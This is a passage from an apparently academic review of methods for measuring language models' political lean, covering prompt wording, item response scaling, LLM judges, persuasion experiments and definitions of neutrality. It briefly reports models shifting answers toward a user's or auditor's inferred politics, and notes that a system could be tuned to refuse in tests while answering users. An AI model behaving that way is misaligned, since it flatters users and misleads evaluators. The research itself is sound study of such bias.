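The figure of less than 2% also covers only the shared shift, b. Shifts particular to one model are part of the unexplained remainder, which is 1.5% to 8.2% of the variance and at least four times the shared effect on every scale. The remainder also includes random variation, because each model took each version only once. It is still small, and the published shares imply that ranking these seven models using a single opening phrase would have a reliability of about 0.91 to 0.98.

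The ten phrases came from the study that found the three-point swings in GPT-3.5. Newer models may be less sensitive to these phrases, or the rigid survey format may have limited their effect. Testing the newer models without that format would show which explanation is right.

In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) got nearly the opposite result with another set of seven models. They kept the questions and answer format fixed, and either assigned the models one of 12 political personas, from moderate to extreme, or assigned none. The persona accounted for 88% of the variance on the economic axis and 93% on the social one. They point out that the two studies disagree because they varied different things, and that personas chosen to span the political spectrum were bound to have a large effect.

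*Clash of Languages* tested 11 models in different languages and on different topics. It measured where each model's neutral texts fell between the texts that model wrote for and against a topic.

| Study | What varied besides the model | Share of variance from the model | Share from the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakhawat and colleagues | Ten opening phrases | 90–98% | 0.4–1.7% |
| Bućan and colleagues | Twelve personas, or none | 1–3% | 88–93% |
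| *Clash of Languages* | 16 languages and 14 topics | 12% | 62%, from language |

These percentages describe a particular set of models and prompts, so they don't show whether models in general have stable positions. It is more useful to compare a prompt's effect in points with the typical gap between models. The average economic scores of the 26 models in the main experiment of Sakhawat and colleagues have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. Changing the language shifts scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points, which is about a third to a little over half of the typical difference between models.

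In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) gave seven open models the Political Compass Test with 11 paraphrases of the instructions in each of 14 languages. The Aya Expanse models' scores varied little between paraphrases within a language but differed greatly between languages. For the larger Aya model, 53 of the 91 pairs of languages differed significantly on the social axis. Testing more paraphrases in one language would not reveal these differences. Barmettler also found large effects of language in some models on the Swiss referendums.

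Gurgurov and colleagues take the size of these differences as a sign that the models express different ideologies in different languages. *Navigating the digital spectrum* treats them as measurement drift, because a left-libertarian persona stayed closer to the left-libertarian corner than to the opposite one in every language. That shows the models interpret the political axes in broadly the same way in each language, but doesn't show that their own positions stay the same. Missing answers make the question harder to settle, because the larger Aya model failed to give a usable answer far more often in Persian than in English.

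In *Clash of Languages*, the effect of language was similar across models but depended on the topic, so a language could move the neutral text one way on one topic and the other way on another. A researcher could still rank models on a single topic in a single language, but could not make French and English positions comparable by subtracting a fixed amount.

### Are positions on the voter survey "essentially invariant"?

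Aldahoul and colleagues checked their voter survey by asking 92 questions under five alternative prompts. Three changed the verb in "pretend you are a U.S. voter", one dropped the role, and one asked the model to answer as an LLM. They compared each set of answers with the original using Cohen's κ, and counted a refusal as a change of answer. Agreement averaged about 0.7 for both the new verbs and the prompt without a role, and over 0.6 for the LLM prompt. They conclude that the positions are "essentially invariant" to the verb.

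That is too strong for a κ of 0.7. If a model supports about half of the proposals, chance agreement is 50%, and a κ of 0.7 means that 85% of its answers match, so about 14 of the 92 answers change with the verb. At a κ of 0.6, about 18 change. When the researchers repeated an identical prompt, κ was typically above 0.95, or about two changed answers at most. Most of the changes therefore come from the wording, not randomness.

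κ also doesn't show whether the position moved, because that depends on which way the answers changed. Suppose a model gives the conservative answer to 8 of 46 questions, and every question has a discrimination of 2 and a cutpoint of 0. Its estimated position is −0.78. Seven answers then change, which is about 15%.

| Change in the seven answers | Conservative answers | Estimated position |
|---|---|---|
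| Four become conservative, three become liberal | 9 of 46 | −0.71 |
| All seven become conservative | 15 of 46 | −0.36 |

The share of matching answers is the same in both rows. Changes in both directions would support the researchers' interpretation, while changes in one direction would move the model far along a scale where many models are close together. Publishing a separate position for each wording would show which kind of change occurred.

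The main finding, that the models lean Democratic, is much more certain than the order of the models. On average, about 18% of the models' answers were conservative. Even if every changed answer became conservative, that share would rise to about 33% with a new verb and 38% with the "as an LLM" prompt, still well below half.

These averages also cover only the 33 of 43 models that kept answering under every prompt, so they leave out another form of instability, in which a model stops answering when the prompt changes.

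### Nine positions for one model

Researchers can also treat each combination of model and prompt as a separate respondent. In *Beyond the Surface*, Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) did this with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, using 126 political statements. Each model answered in three roles (its original role, a liberal and a conservative). In each role, the prompt contained no argument, a liberal argument or a conservative argument, which makes nine conditions per model. They used an item response model to estimate an ideal point for each condition, treating refusals as missing data.

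The assigned role had more effect than the arguments. Positions were most spread out when the models were given a conservative role or conservative arguments, and closer together in the liberal conditions. Llama often refused to answer as a conservative, so its positions in that role are based on fewer answers, which alone would make them vary more. But Gemma refused much less often and was still less consistent as a conservative, so refusals probably don't explain the whole pattern.

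A conservative position for one of these models therefore needs a larger margin of error than a liberal one. The result doesn't show how far the conditions are from real liberals and conservatives, because no people responded to the statements. With only two models, the scale mostly reflects how prompts change the models' responses, and those changes may not follow the dimension that divides voters.

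### Echoing the words of the question

Some wording changes shift models' answers in a predictable direction. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models matched questions on contested topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. The matched questions described the same policy in different terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Every model moved toward the side whose terms the question used, by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale.

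Changing the terms reversed the side the model took in 16.9% of pairs among seven open-weight models and 4.2% among three closed models. The closed models differed widely in the multiple-choice format, where GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in less than 1%. The terms in a pair don't always mean the same thing, so some reversals may have been justified.

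Building one side's assumptions into the question had a larger effect, 1.14 points on average. Some of this may come from a tendency to agree with any statement. The multiple-choice version compared agreement with two separate statements, one from each side, and a model that agrees with everything would seem to follow both. The terminology test doesn't have this problem, because both versions ask the same question.

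Models' answers also differed by 0.61 to 1.48 points depending on whether the user was described as liberal or conservative, a much larger effect than that of describing the user's race, age, gender or education. In *Poli-Bias*, stating the user's nationality changed answers about international conflicts, but only one of seven models moved significantly toward the user's country overall. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* examined a separate influence, the inferred politics of the person running the test, but an ordinary survey prompt may contain clues about both the user and the tester.

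An item's wording can affect a model's answer and so distort its estimated position. Sponsors choose a bill's title, and a title in their side's language could lead a model to support a policy it would oppose if it were described in other words. Researchers could write each item in both sides' terms, average the two answers and report the gap between them. The average would depend less on one side's vocabulary, but it would no longer be an answer to the exact text legislators voted on.

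### New versions under the same name

A developer can change a model's position by updating it. Sakhawat and colleagues gave several generations of OpenAI's models the PCT ten times each with the same prompt.

| Model | Economic score | Social score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.81 | −4.90 |
| GPT-4.1 | −4.99 | −5.43 |
| GPT-5 | −5.39 | −6.07 |

The ten runs of each model varied by only about 0.3 points or less, so chance probably doesn't explain the 2.6-point economic move from GPT-4o to GPT-5. But repeating one prompt can't show whether the newer model is further left in general or just reacts differently to that prompt. The same trend also might not appear with other questions. GPT-4o was already among the most liberal models on the voter survey of Aldahoul and colleagues, so its successors have little room to move further left on that survey.

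Updates can also change a model without changing its name. Aldahoul and colleagues used three language models to classify ChatGPT's replies in real political conversations. They classified 16.8% of replies from the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 as liberal and 8.2% as conservative. For the June version, the neutral share rose from 75% to 86.7% and the conservative share fell to 1.9%. The gap between the liberal and conservative shares hardly changed, so a single average would barely have shown the change. But the two versions had different users, who may have asked different questions.

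Given these results, researchers should record the exact model version and date, as Aldahoul and colleagues did. To measure a change, they should give the old and new versions the same items and prompts while the old one is still available, then place both on a scale fitted to data from people. They should be careful with dynamic scaling models that assume gradual movement, because that assumption is reasonable for a country's votes from year to year but could hide a sudden change between two versions of a language model.

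### Adding the prompt to the scaling model

An item response model can include the three parts of a position directly:

Pr(yes) = logistic(β(θ + b + c) − α)

Here θ is the model's average position, b is the shift a prompt causes in all models, and c is the additional shift specific to one model under that prompt. To estimate them, the analyst needs several models that answer under the same set of prompts. The analyst must also fix the averages of b and c at zero, because adding 1 to every θ and subtracting 1 from every b would leave the predictions unchanged.

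The main benefit of using several prompts is a more accurate margin of error. With one prompt, the standard error reflects only the uncertainty from the items. If that is 0.1 and changing the prompt typically moves the model's estimated position by 0.3, the total uncertainty is √(0.1² + 0.3²), or about 0.32. Averaging over ten prompts reduces the prompt's part to about 0.09 and the total to about 0.14, even if the items' part stays at 0.1. Adding a thousand items under the original prompt would still leave the total above 0.3.

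Averaging over prompts is an advantage of the research design more than of scaling, since a questionnaire with fixed scoring can do it just as well. Scaling adds a way to separate kinds of prompt effect. If a new wording makes models answer yes more often regardless of the policy, the analyst can give the yes-saying term γ its own value for each prompt, so that the extra agreement doesn't count as a political shift. This again requires some items where agreeing is the left-wing answer and some where it is the right-wing answer.

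A term for prompt effects can't correct for something that all the prompts have in common. If every prompt tells the model to pretend to be a voter, the effect of that instruction becomes part of θ. The people on the scale answered as themselves, usually with one wording, so their answers can't be used to estimate that effect either. Researchers must also choose which prompts to average over, and an average over survey wordings may differ from one over the questions users ask.

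The formula also assumes that a prompt moves a model along the scale without changing how the items relate to the scale, and this assumption can fail. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) compared the political divisions in models' choices with those among people. Adding verbal labels to the ends of the answer scale moved the models' divisions toward the human pattern in all six comparisons but did not restore the full range of human preferences. When a prompt changes the divisions, β differs between prompts, and a shift in θ no longer describes the prompt's effect. With enough models, analysts can check for this by fitting the items separately under each prompt.

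## Scaling what models write to users

People usually ask a chatbot to explain a policy, draft a speech or settle an argument, and rarely ask how it would vote on a bill. A model could side with the Democrats on every survey question and still write balanced essays, or refuse every question and write slanted ones. Researchers therefore need a way to place texts on a scale too, so they can test whether a position estimated from votes predicts the political slant of what users read.

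### Scaling by word counts

Political scientists have used vocabulary to place manifestos and speeches on political scales for more than twenty years. Wordscores, which Laver, Benoit and Garry introduced in 2003, starts from reference texts with known positions. Suppose a liberal text is at −1 and a conservative text at +1, and "taxpayers" makes up 2 of every 10,000 words in the first and 8 in the second. The conservative text accounts for 80% of the word's use, so the word scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. A new text's position is the average score of its words. Words such as "the" score about 0, which pulls most new texts toward the centre.

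Wordfish, which Slapin and Proksch introduced in 2008, needs no reference texts. It resembles an item response model with words in place of bills. The expected number of times a word appears in a text is

exp(l + f + βθ)

where l allows for the text's length, f for how common the word is, and β for how sharply the word separates texts along the scale. The computer estimates these together with each text's position θ, and the scale needs anchoring just as it does with votes. The dimension it finds is the strongest pattern in word use, which may be topic or style instead of politics.

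Rozado's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Manhattan Institute, 2025) applies the idea of reference texts to language models by comparing their wording with that of Democratic and Republican members of Congress. It reports a consistent left-leaning bias across most AI systems. Such a comparison needs careful matching of topics and genres, because a politician's speech and a chatbot's explanation would use different words even if they expressed the same politics.

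Word counts have other weaknesses with chatbots. Models tend to adopt the terms in the question, so their vocabulary partly reflects the user's. An essay that rebuts a claim also has to repeat the claim's words. The reference texts are also becoming less independent of the models. Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* reports that chatbots helped write around 300 motions in one session of the Swedish parliament.

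### Asking a model for a rating

A language model can read a whole sentence instead of counting its words. In *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, Le Mens and Gallego (2023) asked models to rate texts from 0 (extremely left) to 100 (extremely right), or to reply "NA" if a text had no political content. They placed a politician or a manifesto by averaging the ratings of many tweets or sentences.

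They tested this on four kinds of text: individual tweets by members of Congress, samples of 100 tweets from each of 98 senators, 18 British manifestos, and 36 European Parliament speeches in ten languages. With the best models, the estimates correlated above 0.90 with the benchmarks, which were ratings by people or, for senators, positions based on roll-call votes. The individual tweets were posted after GPT-4's training data ended, so GPT-4 could not have memorised them. Rating 900 tweets cost $1.50 with GPT-4 and £1,626 with human raters.

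A high correlation across two parties can come mostly from telling the parties apart. Suppose two equal-sized parties average −1 and 1, and members' positions have a standard deviation of 0.4 within each party. A rater who knew only each member's party, and gave everyone in it the same score, would get a correlation of 0.93. Correlations within a party are therefore a better test. The best models in this study also tracked differences between members of the same party.

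### Comparing texts in pairs

Instead of asking for a rating, a researcher can show a judge two texts and ask which is more conservative. The Bradley–Terry model turns many such choices into positions:

Pr(judge picks i over j) = logistic(θ<sub>i</sub> − θ<sub>j</sub>)

This is the same logistic function that links votes to ideal points, but it depends on the gap between two texts instead of between a legislator and a cutpoint. Suppose a judge compares three texts in pairs, 15 times per pair.

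| Pair | Text picked as more conservative | Odds | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B, 10 times out of 15 | 2 to 1 | 0.69 |
| B and C | C, 10 times out of 15 | 2 to 1 | 0.69 |
| A and C | C, 12 times out of 15 | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |

Each gap is the natural logarithm of the odds. The first two gaps add up to the third, so placing the texts at −0.69, 0 and 0.69 matches all three exactly. If the judge had picked C over A only 10 times, no positions would match all three results, and the best fit would put neighbouring texts 0.47 apart. If the judge always picked C, C's estimated position would have no limit, like that of a respondent who answers yes to everything.

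The analyst set the scale's zero at B, and the judge's choices don't determine it. Pairwise comparison can therefore show that one text is more conservative than another, but not that either is neutral. Including texts by politicians with known positions would give the scale a human reference point.

In *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions of Politicians*, Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023) used this method on US senators. For each of the 5,151 possible pairs, they gave ChatGPT the senators' names, parties and states and asked which senator was more conservative. Scores from repeated runs correlated at 0.997 or higher. The scores correlated with NOMINATE positions at 0.967 overall, but at 0.838 among Democrats and 0.649 among Republicans.

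Some of the disagreement probably reflects problems with NOMINATE. ChatGPT's choices made Bernie Sanders the most liberal senator, whereas NOMINATE moves him toward the centre, as it did Ocasio-Cortez. The new scores also predicted political activists' judgements of senators better than NOMINATE did. But ChatGPT was judging reputations it had learned in training, not texts, so its success with well-known senators doesn't show how well it would judge an anonymous essay.

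### Ordering is easier than placing

Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, compared the two kinds of question directly. They asked seven models about the emphasis that the four largest parties in Japan and in South Korea put on issues such as environmental protection, not about the parties' positions on those issues. They checked the answers against human coding of the parties' manifestos.

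| Task | Models correct | Best fixed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name the party that emphasises the issue most | 58.1% | 22.2% |
| Place one party on a four-level scale | 22.4% | 37.9% |

Always answering "not a stated priority" would have scored better than the models on the placement task. But when Attia and Chudziak ranked the parties by the models' placements, the top party was correct 52.8% of the time, so the placements ordered the parties fairly well even though the levels were wrong.

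The models had to answer from memory. When the prompt included the correct levels for all four parties, placement accuracy rose to 95.6%, so the models could use the scale but lacked the facts. A judge rating an essay has much more information, so this result doesn't contradict the success of direct rating. It does suggest that a judge's ranking of texts is more reliable than the distance it reports between a text and the centre.

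### When language models judge language models

Studies of chatbots' writing produce far more text than people can read, so most use another language model to judge it. If the judge has a political slant, it may treat a mildly liberal essay as neutral. The judge and the chatbot can share this slant because their developers used similar training data or because both come from the same developer.

The scores correlate highly with human benchmarks, but a correlation can't reveal an error shared by everyone on the scale, as Achen objected in the case of Congress. Such an error would distort the models' distance from neutral without changing their ranking. A judge model that favours texts from its own family would distort the ranking too.

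Narrower questions reduce the problem, because it is easier to settle whether an essay supports the death penalty than whether it is liberal. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3.1 70B as a judge to label each text as only for, mostly for, neutral, mostly against or only against a given issue, or as a refusal. On 500 texts that people had also labelled, the judge sometimes confused "only" with "mostly" but almost never mistook support for opposition. The judge was also one of the eight models tested, but the comparison with human labels makes gross favouritism unlikely.

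Researchers can also use human readers, as in the study of users' perceptions that Stanford Graduate School of Business describes, but readers have political slants too. Researchers can also include politicians' texts, with the names removed, among the texts the judge rates. If the judge rates a moderate Democrat's text as neutral and an equally moderate Republican's text as conservative, researchers can measure the error and correct for it.

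### Replaying real conversations

Aldahoul and colleagues tested models on questions that real users had asked. A classifier found 1,493 political conversations among 42,300 between US users and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and the researchers kept the 1,019 with at most three turns. They sent the first substantive political question from each conversation to five other models. Three judges (GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral's Magistral) then saw all six replies in shuffled order, without the models' names, and labelled each reply as conservative, liberal or neutral. A label counted if at least two judges agreed on it.

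The net liberal lean is the percentage of liberal replies minus the percentage of conservative ones. The last column is calculated from the published percentages and leaves out neutral replies.

| Model | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal | Net liberal lean, in points | Liberal share of replies that took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 replies | 6.5% | 80.8% | 12.8% | +6.3 | 66% |
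| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4% | 66.2% | 20.4% | +7.1 | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.1% | 79.4% | 16.6% | +12.5 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% | 79.6% | 17.6% | +14.8 | 86% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.9% | 76.2% | 20.9% | +18.0 | 88% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.0% | 64.4% | 29.6% | +23.5 | 83% |

Most replies were neutral, which the voter survey could not have shown because it asked models to support or oppose each policy. About 82% of the models' answers on that survey were liberal. The figures in the last column are similar for four of the six models, so forced choices may be a reasonable guide to which side a model takes when it takes one, but not to how often it does so. Mistral has a larger net lean than Claude because it took sides more often, not because it favored one side more heavily when it did.

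Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that all five newer models lean more liberal than the original replies. For Grok, the difference is only 0.8 points, with a standard error of about 2.4 if we treat the replies as independent. Their significance test compares all three percentages at once, and Grok differs clearly from the original replies on this test because it was neutral less often.

About a third of Grok's conservative labels come from 66 conversations about alternate histories involving Nazi Germany. The judges labelled Grok's replies in these conversations as conservative 59.4% of the time. Fiction about a Nazi victory, written at a user's request, is weak evidence of a model's views on taxes or abortion. Without these conversations, Grok's net lean would be between 9 and 12 points.

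The judges often disagreed (average κ = 0.38), even though they all saw the same replies. All three returned valid labels for only 883 of the 1,019 conversations. If the missing ones were unusually contentious, the results may understate how often models take sides. The researchers say that the judges come from laboratories not represented among the models they judged. But Anthropic and Mistral each supplied both a judge and a newer model, and OpenAI supplied a judge and the original replies. Mistral had the largest liberal lean even though it supplied a judge, so simple favouritism doesn't explain the order of the models. Publishing each judge's results separately would show whether the order depends on any one judge.

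### Essays written on request

Real conversations cover some topics more than others because users choose what to ask. Röttger and colleagues combined wording from real requests with a fixed list of issues. They collected 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about", and 212 issues, each in a neutral, a positive and a negative version. Pairing every template with every version of each issue gives 2.49 million prompts, of which they used 636,000 to test eight models from late 2024.

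With neutral prompts, each model took a single stance in at least half of its texts on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o mini did so on 180 issues, and on 111 of them the stance was for or against rather than neutral. Nearly everyone agrees on some of these issues, such as domestic violence, but others are contested, such as gender-inclusive language.

For 20 issues, the researchers could compare the models with American visitors to the website iSideWith. On a scale from −1 (all against) to +1 (all in favour), the models were about 0.3 from Democratic voters on average and about 0.8 from Republican voters. They were closer to the Democrats on 17 of the 20 issues. The visitors were volunteers, and the 20 issues may not represent American politics as a whole.

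The models were also more extreme than either party's voters on ten issues, but this is partly because a party's score averages people who disagree with each other. Democrats scored −0.04 on the death penalty because they were evenly divided, while the models scored around −0.5. An individual Democrat who opposed the death penalty and wrote a hundred essays about it might well score close to −1.

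Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, adapted the method to Sweden's 2026 election. They combined 107 policy proposals with 77 templates and three framings, and collected 148,302 texts from six models in July and August 2026. For 97 proposals, taken from voting-advice questionnaires, they also had the positions of all eight parties in parliament. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored each text from −2, fully against the proposal, to +2, fully in favour. The researchers had not finished checking these scores against human labels.

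The table gives the average distance between three of the models and each party, with the parties ordered from left to right.

| Party | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left Party | 1.72 | 1.78 | 1.92 |
| Green Party | 1.54 | 1.61 | 1.73 |
| Social Democrats | 1.48 | 1.52 | 1.49 |
| Centre Party | 1.54 | 1.52 | 1.66 |
| Liberals | 1.57 | 1.56 | 1.55 |
| Moderates | 1.60 | 1.56 | 1.49 |
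| Christian Democrats | 1.79 | 1.72 | 1.69 |
| Sweden Democrats | 1.72 | 1.68 | 1.57 |

All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but no model's differences between parties were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Chalmers University of Technology's press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), presents this as evidence that most models are near the middle of Swedish politics.

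The distances are weak evidence for that. The parties' positions were all −2, −1, 1 or 2, so a model that wrote a perfectly balanced text on every proposal would be between 1 and 2 points from every party. The closest party would be the one with the mildest answers, whatever its politics. GPT's texts were mostly neutral on 77 of the 107 proposals, so it is close to this case. Publishing the distances for a hypothetical model that scores 0 on every proposal would show how much of the result is due to neutrality.

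The prompts also favoured agreement. In the study's example, even the neutral version asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. No model wrote mostly against any proposal under the neutral framing. Comparing two proposals that point in opposite political directions can separate this tendency to agree from a political lean, as survey items worded in both directions do.

| | Introduce a third legal gender | Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | Habit of supporting (half the sum) | Conservative lean (half the difference) |
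|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | −0.46 | 1.92 | 0.73 | 1.19 |
| Average of the other five | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.81 | −0.02 |

The other five models tended to support both proposals, although one proposal extends legal recognition of gender and the other removes it. Grok also tended to support whatever the prompt proposed, but it leaned clearly conservative. These two proposals were among those that divided the models most, so they don't measure Grok's politics as a whole. But Bruinsma and colleagues found the same pattern on migration and crime, and Grok was further than Claude from the Left Party and closer to the Sweden Democrats. Comparing two models avoids much of the problem with the distances, because both received the same prompts and were compared with the same party positions.

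### Do votes and texts rank models alike?

The studies agree more on which way the models lean than on how they rank. Models lean toward the Democrats on the voter survey, in the replayed conversations and in the American essays. Most models show no clear lean in the Swedish essays, but that study used different prompts and a different comparison group.

| | Votes on bills | Voter survey | Replayed conversations | Swedish essays |
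|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | Among the closest to Democrats by simple agreement | Most conservative family on average | Smallest net liberal lean of the newer models | Most conservative on migration, crime and gender |
| GPT | GPT-5.4 among the most conservative | GPT-4o among the most liberal | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 mostly neutral | Mostly neutral |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Between the parties | Among the most conservative | In the middle of the newer models | Similar to DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral |

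Grok's survey position matches its writing better than its votes on bills do. Agência FAPESP reports a similar result from a Brazilian study of 21 models, where only Grok 4.1 was to the right of the midpoint when the models had no information about the user. Claude and DeepSeek had similar liberal leans in conversation, although Claude's survey position suggested that its lean would be smaller. Few models appear in the same version in more than one column, so we can't calculate a useful correlation between the rankings.

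A proper test would use the same model versions and the same policies for votes and essays. Each essay's stance could then serve as an answer in an ordinal item response model, with neutral essays between support and opposition. Projecting these answers onto a scale fitted to people would give each model a second ideal point, based on its writing, in the same units as the first. Researchers could see whether models that vote further left also write further left.

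### Whether the text changes opinions

In their persuasion experiment, Aldahoul and colleagues tested whether what a model writes changes what its readers think. Each participant considered one proposal on each of four topics: gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, the researchers randomly assigned participants to talk with one of the models that scaling had placed furthest left or right on that topic, to talk with a model told to present both sides, or to have no conversation. The left and right models were either steered to argue their side or left to behave naturally. Participants then supported or opposed the proposal.

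| Comparison | Odds ratio, with 95% confidence interval | Shift toward the model's side, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| All models together | 1.48 (1.28 to 1.72) | +3.5 |
| Unsteered models | 0.98 (0.82 to 1.17) | −0.2 |
| Steered compared with unsteered | 3.36 (2.46 to 4.61) | +10.6 |

Steering therefore accounts for the average effect of 3.5 points. An earlier version of the paper claimed that models were persuasive even when people only wanted information, but the revised experiment found no such effect. Conversations with unsteered models ended on the side of the model's measured position 50% of the time, as we would expect if that position did not affect the outcome. Conversations with steered models did so 60% of the time.

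The result for unsteered models rules out a large effect but not a small one. Converted at the same rate as the published effects, the confidence interval runs from roughly −1.8 to +1.4 points. The researchers cite studies in which a single campaign advertisement moved voters by 0.7 to 2.3 points. Those studies measured vote choice rather than policy views, but an unsteered chatbot could have had an effect near the bottom of that range without the researchers detecting it.

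Other experiments support the finding that deliberate steering works. University of Washington researchers gave Democrats and Republicans a neutral, liberal or conservative version of ChatGPT, and people in both parties who used a biased version moved toward its views. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) describes three experiments that tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people in the UK. The most persuasive arguments were packed with information but also tended to be the least accurate.

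A model's ideal point is a poor measure of its influence, because an instruction to argue one side changed opinions far more than choosing a model from the far left or right of the scale did. The experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues covered only one short chat per topic and recorded opinions immediately afterwards. People who consult the same chatbot for years might respond differently, and testing this would require following them over time.

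## What "neutral" could mean as a measurement

A precise and stable estimate of a language model's position can't show whether the model is neutral until someone decides which position counts as neutral. Some definitions of neutrality ignore the model's position and instead compare how it treats people on opposite sides. The table lists seven definitions and, for each, a way to satisfy it without being neutral in any useful sense.

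| Definition of neutral | Test | Reference group | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the scale's zero | θ = 0 | Whoever or whatever set the zero | Pick a scale whose zero is near the model |
| At the median | θ = the median voter's or legislator's position | One country's voters or one chamber | Balance extreme views on different issues |
| Equally far from the parties | θ = the midpoint between two parties | Whoever represents each party | Pick extreme representatives for one party |
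| Even odds | 50% chance of a yes on every item | None | Answer at random |
| Silence | No political question answered | None | Refuse in tests but answer users |
| Equal treatment | Equally good answers to mirrored requests | None, only the opposite request | Answer both sides equally badly |
| Perceived neutrality | Users of both parties see no slant | The people who rate the answers | Add hedges without changing the substance |

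### Three centres on one scale

On the voter-survey scale of Aldahoul and colleagues, the average strong Democrat is at 0, the average strong Republican is at 1 and the median voter is at about 0.30. Suppose a model is also at 0.30. Its slant is its position θ minus a reference point r:

slant = θ − r

If r is the median voter's position, the model's slant is zero. If r is 0.50, the midpoint between the two groups of strong partisans, the slant is −0.20, and the model leans left. A model at 0.50 would be neutral relative to that midpoint but 0.20 to the right of the median voter.

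Neutral could also mean the scale's own zero, which principal components analysis normally puts at the average respondent. On the overall survey scale, strong Democrats average about −3 and strong Republicans about +4.2, so zero is about 42% of the way from the first group to the second. A model at 0.30 would again be slightly to the left, though the comparison is rough because the 0.30 figure comes from separate scales for each issue.

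A good argument for the median is that if people vote by distance on a single dimension, no proposal can beat the median voter's ideal point in a majority vote. The midpoint is appealing because it treats two parties equally, however many supporters each has. But a party can move the midpoint by becoming more extreme. If strong Republicans moved from 1 to 1.4 and nobody else changed, the midpoint would move from 0.50 to 0.70, and a model that stayed at 0.50 would now lean left. The midpoint also requires exactly two parties. If three parties are at −2, 0 and 2, no position is equally far from all of them.

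The median legislator is a less stable reference than the median voter. Suppose a chamber has 51 members on the left, from −0.8 to −0.3, and 50 on the right, from 0.3 to 0.8. The median member is at −0.3. If the right won one seat from the left in a by-election, the median would move to 0.3, and a model at −0.3 would go from neutral to clearly left-leaning.

The reference point can also move even if no one changes their mind. Aldahoul and colleagues fitted separate scales to the 2022 and 2024 surveys, and the average strong Democrat scored −3.06 in 2022 and −2.53 in 2024. A model at −2.7 would be to the right of the average strong Democrat in 2022 and to the left in 2024. The difference may come from the questions and the fitting rather than from a change in voters' views, so tracking a model's slant over time requires questions that voters answered in both years.

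A developer with users in many countries can't put one model at every country's median. It could vary the model's answers by country, but then two people asking the same question about taxes would get different answers because of where they live. Fixed questionnaires don't address this choice, which is why *Navigating the digital spectrum* treats coordinates on the Political Compass Test (PCT) as relative positions in a fixed historical framework. The reference can matter even within one country. Barmettler's models were to the left of the average Swiss member of parliament but close to the middle of the party system.

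### Neutral on average or on each issue

A model can match the median voter overall if its differences from that voter on individual issues offset one another. To check for this, an analyst can compare the gap between the model's average position and the median voter's average with the average size of the gap on each issue, ignoring direction. The table shows both measures, calculated from the eight issue positions that Aldahoul and colleagues published for 2022.

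| Model | Gap between the averages | Average size of the gap on each issue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.52 | 0.52 |
| Mistral Large | −0.34 | 0.44 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | +0.04 | 0.33 |
| Phi 3.5 MoE | −0.02 | 0.57 |

Phi 3.5 MoE is the most neutral of the four models when its positions are averaged across issues, but the least neutral when each issue is measured separately. GPT-4o is to the left of the median voter on every issue, so its distance from the median is the same by both measures.

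A model that matches the median voter on every issue also matches on average, but correcting the average can move a model away from the median on individual issues. All four models are 0.60 to the left of the median voter on health care. Suppose a developer can't change that but has put a model at the median on the other seven issues. The model's average slant would be −0.60/8, or about −0.08. To bring the average to zero, the developer would have to push the model to the right on issues where it was already neutral.

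The average also depends on how much each issue counts. Claude 4.6 Sonnet is slightly to the right of the median voter when all eight issues count equally, but it is on the Democratic side of zero on the overall scale, which weights questions by how well they separate voters.

### Even odds on every question

Some people would call a model neutral if it was equally likely to support or oppose any proposal. This sounds like a position in the centre of the scale, but it isn't a position at all. A respondent has even odds on item j only at its cutpoint:

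θ = α<sub>j</sub>/β<sub>j</sub>

A respondent would therefore have to be at every cutpoint at once to have even odds on every item. This is impossible in the worked example, where the tax cut has a cutpoint of −0.5 and the spending freeze has a cutpoint of 0.5. A respondent at 0, halfway between them, is fairly likely to support the tax cut and oppose the spending freeze.

An item's cutpoint is the position on the scale at which a respondent is equally likely to give either answer. A respondent with a political position θ can therefore have even odds on every item only if all the cutpoints are the same. If the cutpoints differ and a language model still has even odds on every item, its answers can't depend on θ in the way the scale assumes, and a central score shows a lack of political signal.

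Such a model would also be far from the public on many questions. Compared with the respondents Fowler and colleagues analysed, it would give the conservative answer 35 percentage points less often on long prison sentences for repeat offenders and 32 points more often on making abortion illegal.

### Declining to answer

A model that answers no political questions has no ideal point to estimate. A Bayesian scaling model would still give it a position, usually the centre, but that position would come only from the prior. Bućan and colleagues avoid mistaking refusal for neutrality by leaving refusals out of the score.

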